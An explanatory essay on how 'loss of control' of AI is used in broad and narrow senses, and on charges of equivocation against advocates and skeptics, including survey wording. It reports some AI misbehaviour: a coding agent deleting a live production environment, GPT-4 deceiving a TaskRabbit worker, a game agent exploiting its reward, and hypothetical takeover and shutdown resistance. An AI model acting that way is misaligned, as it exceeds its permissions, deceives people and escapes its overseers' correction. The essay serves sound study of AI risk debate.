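# Broad and narrow definitions of AI loss of control, and the charge of switching between them

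## Two senses of loss of control, and how to test a charge of switching

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety and policy, "loss of control" refers to situations in which people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term appears in bills, companies' safety policies and expert panels' reports to governments, but not always with the same meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, looked for a common definition and did not find one. The definitions they read differ on how capable the AI must be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they could ever regain control.

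"Loss of control" is mostly used in two senses. In the broad sense, people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, even if the failure is brief and someone repairs it. In the narrow sense, AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly.

An incident at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025 is an example of loss of control in the broad sense. According to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent with a routine bug to fix chose to delete the production environment (the live system) and rebuild it. The service came back after 13 hours. Loss of control in the narrow sense has not happened. The usual example is a takeover in which an agent escapes the computers it started on, acquires money and computing power by itself, and nobody manages to shut it down. Bollinger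 and colleagues judge that current systems have not fully shown the abilities this would need, though they think the gap is narrowing fast.

Some critics say that people who warn about AI defend the broad sense and then draw conclusions about the narrow one. Some of the people they criticize reply that skeptics refute only the narrow sense and then dismiss the whole concern. Both complaints are about reasoning, so settling them requires looking at what particular people argued, not finding out how dangerous AI is.

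### How bad, and by what route

Broad and narrow definitions differ in how severe and how lasting a loss of control must be to count. Definitions also differ in how control is lost.

Loss of control can be active, where AI systems undermine human control, or passive, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee the systems making them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) credits the short version of this distinction to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), passive loss of control happens when competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then grow more complex or opaque until nobody can practically intervene.

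*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the passive kind in more detail. AI systems begin with emails and administrative chores. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that allow it, so they give in. Armies come to depend on automated defences that no government could remove without endangering the country. Each of these "small, apparently sensible decisions" saves somebody time or money, but together they leave people at the margins of their own economy, without a coup or any machine disobeying anyone.

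Whether a loss of control is active or passive doesn't determine how severe it is. An active loss can be trivial, as when an agent switches off a monitoring tool and an engineer switches it back on the same afternoon, or permanent, as in a takeover. A passive loss can be trivial if a team stops reading its agent's output for a month, until a new manager makes them start again. The erosion described in *Superintelligence Strategy* is also passive, but perhaps permanent.

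Authors make these two choices separately, so a definition that includes small failures may or may not include passive ones. Stix and colleagues use a severity scale that runs from inconvenience to human extinction, but they leave human disempowerment out of their study. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* defines both active and passive loss of control but examines only active loss from AI that seeks power.

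### Why the broad claim is easier to defend

Widening the definition of loss of control can only raise the probability that the sentence "loss of control will happen" is true, because more kinds of event would make it true. The Amazon outage has already made it true in the broad sense, whereas the narrow sense requires something that has never happened before.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. This definition is reasonable, and it would suit someone who keeps a register of incidents and wants to include small ones. But saying that AI has caused a loss of control implies less when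 small losses count. A 13-hour outage is a reason to restrict what coding agents may delete, but calling it a loss of control doesn't settle whether it is also a reason for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Stix and colleagues expect that the lack of a clear definition will lead to "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control, and that this will feed skepticism about actual loss of control.

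### Equivocation

The simplest mistake to make with a term like this is equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines it as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term by using it in one sense the first time and another the second. In the stock example, the premises are that death is the end of life and that the end of life is happiness, and the conclusion is that to be dead is to be happy. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second.

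Aristotle argues in *On Sophistical Refutations* that people fall for such switches because they reason with names as they calculate with counters, assuming that whatever holds for the names also holds for the things they stand for. But the number of names is limited and the number of things is not, so one name has to stand for several things. One of his examples is the sophist's claim that those who know are the ones who learn, which relies on the fact that "learn" could mean either acquiring knowledge or understanding something by using knowledge one already has.

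An argument about AI can have the same shape:

- AI systems already slip out of people's control.
- If AI slips out of people's control, humanity faces catastrophe.
- So humanity already faces catastrophe.

In the broad sense, the first line is true but the second is false, because what happened at Amazon affected its customers and not humanity as a whole. In the narrow sense, the second line is plausible but the first is false, so no single sense makes both lines true. In practice, nobody states the argument this plainly. The two lines appear several pages apart, and the reader draws the conclusion.

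An advocate can repair the argument by adding a bridging claim, a stated reason why evidence of loss of control in the broad sense makes the narrow sense more likely. Research by Bollinger and colleagues could support such a claim. They found that human oversight decays as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually give away authority without meaning to. If that process compounds and nobody reverses it, small lapses do lead towards a permanent, passive loss. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, but critics can challenge it because it is stated openly.

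Chin and colleagues complain that writers often leave out this step. They say writers blur losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world as people want, and imply that the first leads to the second without making clear how. Their distinction concerns what people lose control of, while the broad–narrow distinction concerns how badly they lose it, but the missing step is the same. They also give a reason to doubt that the step is easy. Control exists at several levels, and a loss at a lower level need not spread to higher ones. For example, a company that cannot predict what its coding agent will do may still be able to revoke the agent's password.

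### Motte and bailey

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named a related manoeuvre after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a mound with a stone tower on it, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around it, with a ditch that stops only light attacks. People live in the bailey, withdraw to the tower when attackers press hard, and return once the attackers give up. A doctrine has this structure when it combines a claim its supporters want but can barely defend with a duller one they can easily defend.

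Shackel's simplest case is the Troll's Truism, a single ambiguous sentence by which "an exciting falsehood may trade on a trivial truth". His example comes from the argument over whether science describes an independent reality. Some theorists had written as if reality itself were a social construction. When critics attacked this view, the literary scholar Stanley Fish answered that of course the world is real and that people construct only the vocabularies in which they describe it, a claim hardly anybody disputes.

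In the debate over AI loss of control, the motte is the broad claim that people sometimes fail to direct, correct or stop AI systems. The bailey is the narrow claim that AI is likely to escape human control permanently, along with any drastic measures this claim would justify.

The comparison is imperfect in two respects. Shackel's motte is a position nobody wants to hold for its own sake, whereas many engineers care about the broad claim for its own sake because outages are expensive. Shackel also calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, which seems too strong here. If an advocate retreats to the broad claim whenever someone questions the narrow one, that is good evidence that the advocate has not defended the narrow claim, but it is no evidence that the claim is false, since someone else may have a proper argument for it.

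Shackel later returned to the idea on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, because people had started to call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. He wrote that strictly it isn't one, because a fallacy is a bad argument and a doctrine is a collection of propositions. The retreat to the motte doesn't generally require a word to change its meaning either, since a speaker can stop asserting the bolder claim for a while. A speaker commits a fallacy when they present arguments for the motte as if they were arguments for the bailey, most crudely in the form "Motte, therefore Bailey". Equivocation and the motte-and-bailey are therefore separate faults, but they easily occur together with "loss of control", because the same three words name both the motte and the bailey.

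### Straw man and weak man

Skeptics are accused of a different fallacy, the straw man. A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view, which the speaker substitutes because it is easier to refute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one person holds that industrialization causes global warming, and an opponent refutes the claim that industrialization causes every ill of mankind. The first person never made the second claim, and even if she had, its falsity would not make the first claim false.

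With AI, the second error is usually the one that matters. Some people do predict takeover, so a skeptic who attacks that prediction isn't necessarily distorting anyone's view. But refuting that narrow claim doesn't refute the broad one. Aristotle required a genuine refutation to contradict "not merely the name, but the reality". A skeptic who disproves takeover and then declares loss of control a myth has contradicted only the name, because the broad claim uses the same term to cover more than takeover.

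*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) identified a version of the straw man fallacy that doesn't require distorting an opponent's argument. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (Ribeiro, 2008) summarises the distinction. In the representation form, a speaker misrepresents the strength of an opponent's argument. In the selection form, which Talisse calls the weak man, the speaker picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the whole opposition. In Scientific American's *Getting Duped*, Talisse and Yvonne Raley gave the example of the activist David Horowitz, who attacked the views of one radical scholar, Ward Churchill, and then treated Churchill as representative of a substantial part of American academia. That argument would mislead even if every quotation from Churchill were accurate.

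It misleads listeners who don't know the debate. A commenter on *The weak man*, a post on The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, explained that such listeners take the defeated argument for the best one available, so they see no reason to wait for a reply.

Still, weak arguments need answering, and they often have the largest audience. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey (2014) imagine a woman who has heard many arguments against gay marriage and picks out the silliest, a blogger's claim that it would leave nothing to stop him marrying his box turtle. She refutes it without pretending to have dealt with the others, and Aikin and Casey find no fallacy in this. They would fault her for using the easy win to close the discussion too early, or to suggest that the other side is not worth hearing. So a skeptic may rebut only takeover stories, but she would be wrong to conclude from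 this that nobody need worry about controlling AI.

Takeover is also not necessarily the weak man just because it is the boldest claim. Bold claims need more support, but some have it, so whether a given takeover argument is among the weaker ones depends on how much support it has.

Aikin and Casey also describe the reverse error, the iron man, in which a defender improves somebody's claim and so makes its critic look foolish. Their example is the American politician Eric Cantor, who denied on television that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him with the much safer point that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's presidency, and accused the interviewer, who had been right, of dishonesty. The same thing can happen with AI when an advocate predicts takeover, a critic objects, and a third person explains that the advocate only meant that AI systems are hard to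 steer. The third person has retreated to the motte on the advocate's behalf, and the critic appears to have attacked a straw man.

### Questions for each side

Four questions test the charge that an advocate has switched senses:

1. Did the same speaker use both senses?
2. Did the speaker use evidence for one sense to support a conclusion about the other?
3. Did the speaker state a bridging claim?
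4. Did the speaker retreat to the broad claim when pressed, and later return to the narrow one?

The charge of switching fails if the speaker used only one sense. A speaker who used both senses but kept the evidence for each separate may have used confusing vocabulary but did not equivocate. A speaker equivocates only by using evidence for one sense to support a claim about the other without stating a bridging claim that connects them. If the speaker did state a bridging claim, the charge fails even if that claim is weak, because the critic is then disputing a claim about AI rather than the use of a word.

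Retreat and return is harder to prove because it takes at least three statements in order: the bold claim, the modest claim under pressure, and the bold claim again with no new argument. A single article rarely contains all three. Two quotations from different years don't establish it, since the person may have changed their mind.

The questions for a charge against a skeptic run in parallel:

1. Who holds the version that the skeptic attacks?
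2. Is it the strongest version on offer?
3. How far does the skeptic's conclusion reach?

If nobody makes the argument a skeptic attacks, the skeptic has built a straw man. Aikin and Casey call it a hollow man when the opponent is invented too, and the usual sign is the phrase "some say." If somebody makes the argument but others make a stronger one, whether the criticism is fair depends on what the skeptic concludes. The skeptic can fairly say of a weak argument that "this takeover argument fails," but claiming that "loss of control is science fiction" requires answering the best arguments for the narrow sense and addressing the broad sense too.

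Many real accusations are made against an unnamed "they" who talk about misbehaving agents one day and extinction the next. But these may be different people. One researcher might record outages and never predict a takeover, while another predicts one on theoretical grounds and never cites an outage. A critic who reads both in the same week may get a strong impression that a movement is changing its position, even though neither researcher has changed theirs. Shackel makes the same point in his *Practical Ethics* post, where he says that it isn't a fallacy for different people to say different things, because a fallacy needs a single argument.

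He says a critic may fairly object that some people advance the bailey under cover from others who defend the motte, but only if they have all declared their adherence to a common doctrine. A critic of a group therefore has to show that such a doctrine exists. Signatures under a joint statement are decent evidence of one, but employment in the same field is not. Even then, the criticism applies to the doctrine and how its adherents use it, and doesn't show that any individual has equivocated. Skeptics are entitled to the same protection, since one skeptic isn't responsible for another's overreach.

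A charge of switching is harder to judge when the text is a consensus assessment, in which many appointed experts jointly state what the evidence shows and where they disagree. Each expert may have had a single sense in mind throughout and still have signed a text that contains both.

### Two experts who agree

Different senses of "loss of control" can also make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two experts, Ruth and Tom, consider a broad event and a narrow one. The broad event is that, before 2040, the operators of a major AI system try to stop it and fail for at least a day. The narrow event is the same, except that nobody ever regains control. The broad event needs a threshold such as a day because, if any brief failure counted, it would already have happened and its probability would be 100%. Ruth and Tom agree on every fact and every forecast, and both give the broad event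 60% and the narrow event 2%.

A journalist asks Ruth and Tom how likely loss of control is. Ruth, thinking of the broad event, answers 60%, while Tom, thinking of the narrow one, answers 2%. Their published answers differ by a factor of thirty, and readers will probably conclude that one of them has poor judgment.

Every narrow event here is also a broad event, because operators who never regain control have certainly lacked it for a day. In that case:

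P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(narrow given broad)

Ruth and Tom's numbers give 0.02 = 0.60 × P(narrow given broad), so P(narrow given broad) is about 3.3%. They think roughly one in thirty futures with a serious failure of control also has a permanent one.

Irene has a real disagreement with Ruth and Tom. She accepts the 60% but puts the last term at 50%, which makes the narrow event 30% likely. They disagree only about the last term, so a bridging claim worth arguing about has to give a reason for setting that term high. More stories about failed shutdowns will not settle the dispute if they only raise the 60%. Even if the broad event were certain and the last term stayed the same, Ruth and Tom's figure for the narrow event would rise only from 2% to 3.3%.

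That small rise is real, so a skeptic who calls ordinary failures irrelevant to the narrow sense is wrong too, at least when the events are nested like this. The details of a failure can also raise or lower the last term. It would rise if the system had worked to prevent its own shutdown, and fall if engineers had stopped the system on the second day without much trouble, since that is some evidence that such failures stay repairable.

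The formula breaks down when a narrow event can happen without the broad one. Different deadlines are enough to cause this: a permanent loss in 2060 is not a case of a failure before 2040. So is deliberate release, which *Superintelligence Strategy* lists among the ways to lose control, since a person who sets a powerful system loose on purpose may never try to stop it. Passive loss is the most important exception. In the story of small, sensible decisions, every system might obey every command to the end. If the narrow event is simply that AI ends up outside anyone's effective control for good, by whatever route, the sum needs a second part:

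P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(narrow given broad) + P(no broad) × P(narrow given no broad)

Suppose Ruth and Tom think that, in the 40% of futures with no failed shutdown, there is a 1% chance of permanent loss by the passive route. That adds 0.4 percentage points, bringing their total to 2.4%. If engineers then invented an off-switch that never fails, the probability of the broad event would fall to zero, but with the passive risk unchanged, the narrow event would still have a 1% chance of happening.

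## The charge against advocates: the 2023 extinction letters and their critics

Two open letters in 2023 made the fear of uncontrollable AI a public issue. In March the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement with hundreds of prominent signatories, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

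The word "control" doesn't appear in the Center for AI Safety's sentence, so the signatories couldn't have used it there in two senses. They named an outcome, extinction, without specifying a cause. Their wording covers both a rogue superintelligence and terrorists who use an obedient AI to design a virus.

The pause letter does use "control" in two senses. The institute used the broad sense when it wrote that labs were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". In the next paragraph it asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", which sounds like the narrow sense. The letter doesn't explain how a lab's unreliable control over a model would lead to a civilization losing control of its future. The footnotes don't separate the two senses either. A single note on AI's "profound risks to society and humanity"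 lists Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* together with a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models.

Critics can fairly point to the missing bridging claim. But the institute asked for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, which someone could want because of the broad claim alone. The letter would be a clearer case of equivocation if the pause made sense only under the narrow definition.

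### A retreat on paper

Nine days after the letter, the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). One answer was for readers who still think artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that rivals the best humans at almost any task) is hype. It said "That's OK" and turned to other dangers, including criminal misuse of today's systems. It also said that researchers had shown a drug-discovery model could generate biochemical weapons, that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and that a person had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

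Less than four weeks later, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, warned of human extinction in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). A bold claim in March was thus followed by a modest one for doubters and then another bold one in April, which is the order a motte-and-bailey requires.

The charge still fails. The institute kept asserting the bolder claim, since a few lines earlier it had said it assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". Tegmark also answered with his own arguments. He cited the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence. He added that such a system could wipe people out without hating them, much as people wiped out the West African black rhino.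 Those arguments may be wrong, but he didn't use chatbot scandals to support them. He listed bias, surveillance and job losses separately, as "side effects" that also deserve more attention.

### What the critics argued

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues answered the letters that July in a Noema magazine article, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They granted that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone but called this "an extremely unlikely scenario". They wrote that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. They argued that AI depends on people for chips, electricity and raw materials, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep them alive. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. Before that happened,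 people would have many chances to intervene, which the article calls checkpoints.

The checkpoints help only if people are still able and willing to use them, and in a passive loss of control people may not be.

The essay also argues that a new global priority takes attention from others, because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. Richards and his co-authors compare the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction would outrank every other problem no matter how improbable it was.

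None of these criticisms is a charge of switching senses. Richards and colleagues think most of the researchers who raise the alarm are sincere. They also accept that flawed AI far short of superintelligence could kill millions of people, for instance if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety about what should be a global priority. Richards later said he would have backed a statement that researchers need to consider extinction from AI.

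### "Rogue AI takeover"

The accusation of switching came in September 2023, when three of the four authors, Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, spoke to an interviewer from the AI safety community. They asked to discuss "rogue AI takeover" instead of "x-risks from AI" (existential risks) because they were wary of the claim shifting during the discussion. Sridhar said she had seen motte-and-bailey tactics, in which somebody introduces an AI with its own goals, then replaces it with a human organization that uses a powerful AI.

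The change here is in who does the damage, not in whether the failure is brief or permanent. An army that seizes power with the help of AI may have perfect control over its systems. If it does, nobody has lost control of an AI in either sense, even if everyone else ends up just as badly off.

The change matters because an objection to the rogue machine may not apply to the army. If AI needs people to keep the power stations running, that is some reason to doubt that a machine would choose to exterminate them, but not that a dictator would turn a machine on his enemies. "X-risk" covers both cases because it refers only to a result. "Rogue AI takeover" also specifies who causes it, so someone who has agreed to discuss it can't bring in the dictator halfway through without visibly changing the subject. The drawback is that the term also excludes passive loss of control, in which people give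 away decisions bit by bit and nobody takes over anything.

Lajoie made a different complaint. He said that when he explains why extinction doesn't greatly worry him, people typically bring up risks that are very bad but not existential and imply that he denies those too, though he accepts that AI could do grave harm.

Neither account clearly passes the test for switching. In Sridhar's, one speaker uses both scenarios, but she doesn't report the speaker going back to the rogue machine afterwards. Without that return, the speaker may just have offered another reason to worry about the same outcome. Lajoie describes something closer to a straw man, since he says that extinction is unlikely and people answer him as if he had said AI is harmless.

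Neither account can be checked, because there are no names, dates or transcripts. This matters because Lajoie objects to what people implied, which depends heavily on the words they used. It's plausible that such conversations happen, but the interview doesn't show how often they do or that any particular person was at fault.

The vocabulary makes them more likely. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people who turn powerful AI into a weapon to systems that slip beyond human control, so the word covers both of Sridhar's scenarios.

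### Loose wording or strategy

Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction is a business strategy. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe, makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He begins with the tobacco executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to respond to damaging science by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control their own creations.

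Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a moratorium, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and the issues under discussion included discrimination and deepfakes. By September the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He adds that Musk had diverted attention before, by promoting his "hyperloop" in 2013 to block a high-speed railway in California.

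This charge is about shifting attention, which an executive could do while using every term consistently. The evidence for it also has innocent explanations. A company might sincerely want a pause and still refuse to stop alone while its rivals carried on. The Future of Life Institute described this pressure within days of the letter. The letter asked for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and a government moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop. Someone trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for these measures, though talk of extinction may still have distracted politicians, regardless of intent.

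To show that the ambiguity is deliberate, a critic would need evidence that somebody chose it. An internal memo recommending "loss of control" because readers will take it in two ways would be enough, as would drafts in which an editor replaced a precise term with a vague one and said why. It would be weaker but still useful evidence if a company kept using a figure for the wrong event after its own staff had pointed out the mistake, because carelessness would then be a poor explanation. Kayser-Bril offers no such evidence. He suggests that AI executives perhaps agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in spring 2023, then says it is more likely that they saw the power of the story and pressed ahead. Nobody appears to have produced better evidence so far.

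An episode from September 2026 shows how hard it is to infer intent from wording alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that people widely took this for either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Readers of the same post thus disagreed about whether it was calculated. Hubinger wrote unambiguously that AI "could kill all humans", so even if the post had been marketing, it would not have been equivocation.

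### Survey figures and the questions behind them

Loose wording is easier to prove when it describes a statistic, because anyone can compare the figure with the survey question behind it. Many of the figures in this debate come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers.

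In both years, one question asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% both times. The share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

Katja Grace, the lead author, thought in retrospect that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, as she wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). So she added questions about a more specific event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent who got one of these questions saw only one version, and the versions named different causes.

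| Cause named in the question | Median in 2022 (answers) | Median in 2023 (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (655) |

None of these questions measures the probability of extinction alone, because they all combine it with severe disempowerment. Someone who thought extinction had a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment a further 9% would answer 10%, and so would someone who gave extinction a 10% chance and permanent disempowerment none. Permanent disempowerment is close to loss of control in the narrow sense, so combining the two is a reasonable way to ask about irreversible disasters in general, but the answers can't be separated afterwards into a probability for each.

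Only the question with the 10% median mentions control. "Future AI advances" could also cause extinction through a person who uses AI to build a weapon. A disaster caused by inability to control AI is a special case of a disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts noticed this in 2022 and suggested that the difference may have been noise, since different people answered each question, or the result of the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one.

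With about 150 answers to each question, noise was a reasonable explanation for the difference between them. It became less plausible in 2023, when much larger groups gave the same medians. The means that year were 16.2% for AI advances and 19.4% for inability to control. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce one as large. Mentioning control probably did raise people's estimates, so the wording in this debate can change forecasts as well as how people interpret them.

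### How the figures travelled

The people who ran the survey were the first to shorten the event to human extinction. In her 2022 post, Grace called the 5% figure the median chance of "human extinction from AI in general" and gave the full wording in a footnote. Grace and colleagues also put the bundled questions under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

Tegmark then mentioned only extinction, writing in his TIME essay that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He linked to the 2022 survey, where two results could be his source. One is that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that machines outperform people at everything. The other is the median answer of 10%, from 162 people, to the question about inability to control AI. Neither question was about extinction alone. Only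 17% of those contacted answered the survey, so "half of AI researchers" also overstates whose views it measured.

Tegmark used the figure to compare AI with an asteroid that half of all astronomers think has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone. The correct comparison would be with an asteroid that might either kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently powerless. Most people would want to deflect that asteroid too, so the error hardly weakens his conclusion, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what researchers believe about extinction.

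Gizmodo made a different mistake with the 2023 results when it reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% was the median for the questions that didn't mention control. The question about control had a median of 10%, so the article halved the figure, and it also narrowed the event to extinction. Not all such errors make AI sound more dangerous, which is some evidence that many of them are ordinary carelessness.

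Even people who know that definitions differ make this mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but on the same page gives researchers' "extinction risk" within 100 years as 14.4%. That figure was the mean estimate for either extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the median was 5%.

Other advocates quote the surveys properly, so the criticism of Tegmark does not apply to everyone who shares his fears. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, gives the 38% figure with the original wording, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and the condition that AI can outperform humans at all tasks. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also quotes the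 2022 wording exactly.

### Newer surveys

The 2022 and 2023 surveys record what researchers thought before the leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and AI-assisted research that Axios described in 2026. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon".

More recent surveys ask about different events or question different people, so their results can't simply be used to update the old medians. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking for probabilities at all, because this hides researchers' diversity and uncertainty. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, while "alignment and control",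 a separate category, accounted for 4.0% and malicious use for 10.6%.

Separating those two categories improves on the AI Impacts wording. One respondent, whose answer was filed under "alignment and control", worried about high-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share people's interests, which needn't involve extinction. But the 3% doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. The 3% is also a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the older 5% median, which is a probability.

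*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a threshold of harm instead of extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance, within five years, of catastrophic outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing such outcomes. These thresholds are easier to compare with later events than "extremely bad", but they also group very different outcomes together, since a financial crash that kills nobody counts along with a pandemic.

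*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused the earlier bundled question with small changes. Before an event at Harvard, the audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the figure for researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried about it than most, so their answers are little evidence of what researchers think.

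### Whether a shared cause justifies a shared name

The advocates' best reply is that the harms form a range with a common cause. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) makes this point even though it rejects the alarm. Developers already struggle to specify what they want. In one experiment, they rewarded an agent for collecting points in a racing game, and it learned to circle for points without finishing the race. A far more capable system with a badly specified goal might resist anyone who tried to stop it. If misalignment, a tendency to act against people's intentions, causes both minor and catastrophic failures, it makes sense to study them together and give them one name.

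Doctors speak of tuberculosis both when the bacteria lie dormant and when they are destroying someone's lungs, because it is the same infection. But no doctor would tell a patient with the dormant form that she faces the death rate of the active one. She would want to know how often the dormant form becomes active. Advocates who use "loss of control" for both mild and severe cases should likewise tell their audience how often the mild ones become severe, because the audience can't learn that from the shared name.

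The reply also leaves out some dangers that advocates sometimes cite. When the Future of Life Institute answered people who doubt AGI, its example of GPT-4 deceiving a worker fitted the common cause, misalignment, fairly well, at least on Brookings's account, in which the researchers hadn't wanted the model to lie. Its example of biochemical weapons didn't fit, because a model that designs poisons for someone who asks for them is doing as it is told. Misalignment also doesn't explain the danger of Sridhar's organization with a powerful and obedient AI. These dangers may be just as serious, but advocates need a separate argument for them.

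A common cause doesn't settle how urgent the worst case is, either. Brookings concluded in July 2025 that there was plenty of time, partly because it saw no sign that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. That reason has held up poorly. Brookings also suggested that work on today's misalignment might provide clues to the later kind. This suggestion has held up better, and it gives both camps a reason to fund the same research while they disagree about extinction.

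Some advocates already make these distinctions explicit. Axios quoted a warning from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. He expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they create it before they have better ways to align it, and added that "most people could die" if that happens. He specifies that the loss of control is permanent, and he treats the deaths as a possible consequence of it, not part of its definition. Critics can dispute either claim, but they can't fairly accuse him of conflating the two.

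## The counter-charge: skeptics who answer only the takeover scenario

Skeptics face the opposite complaint, that they show that a rogue superintelligence is implausible and then talk as if people were certain to keep control of AI. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if someone proved that no machine will ever seek power, coding agents could still delete live systems, and a government could still lose control passively to obedient software. The government's loss might be permanent, so the proof wouldn't rule out even the narrow sense of loss of control.

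Skeptics who argue that people will stay in control because there will be no takeover also need to assume that a power-seeking machine is the only way people could lose control. This assumption is the skeptics' counterpart to a bridging claim. They can defend it, and the complaint is fair only against those who rely on it without saying so.

### A complaint that is hard to find in print

The counter-charge rarely appears in print. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) come closest to making it in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. They reconstruct three arguments that skeptics make in the media and find all three unconvincing. They say they care more about a plausible line of thought than about what any particular critic believes, so their paper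 can't be used to show that any particular skeptic overreached.

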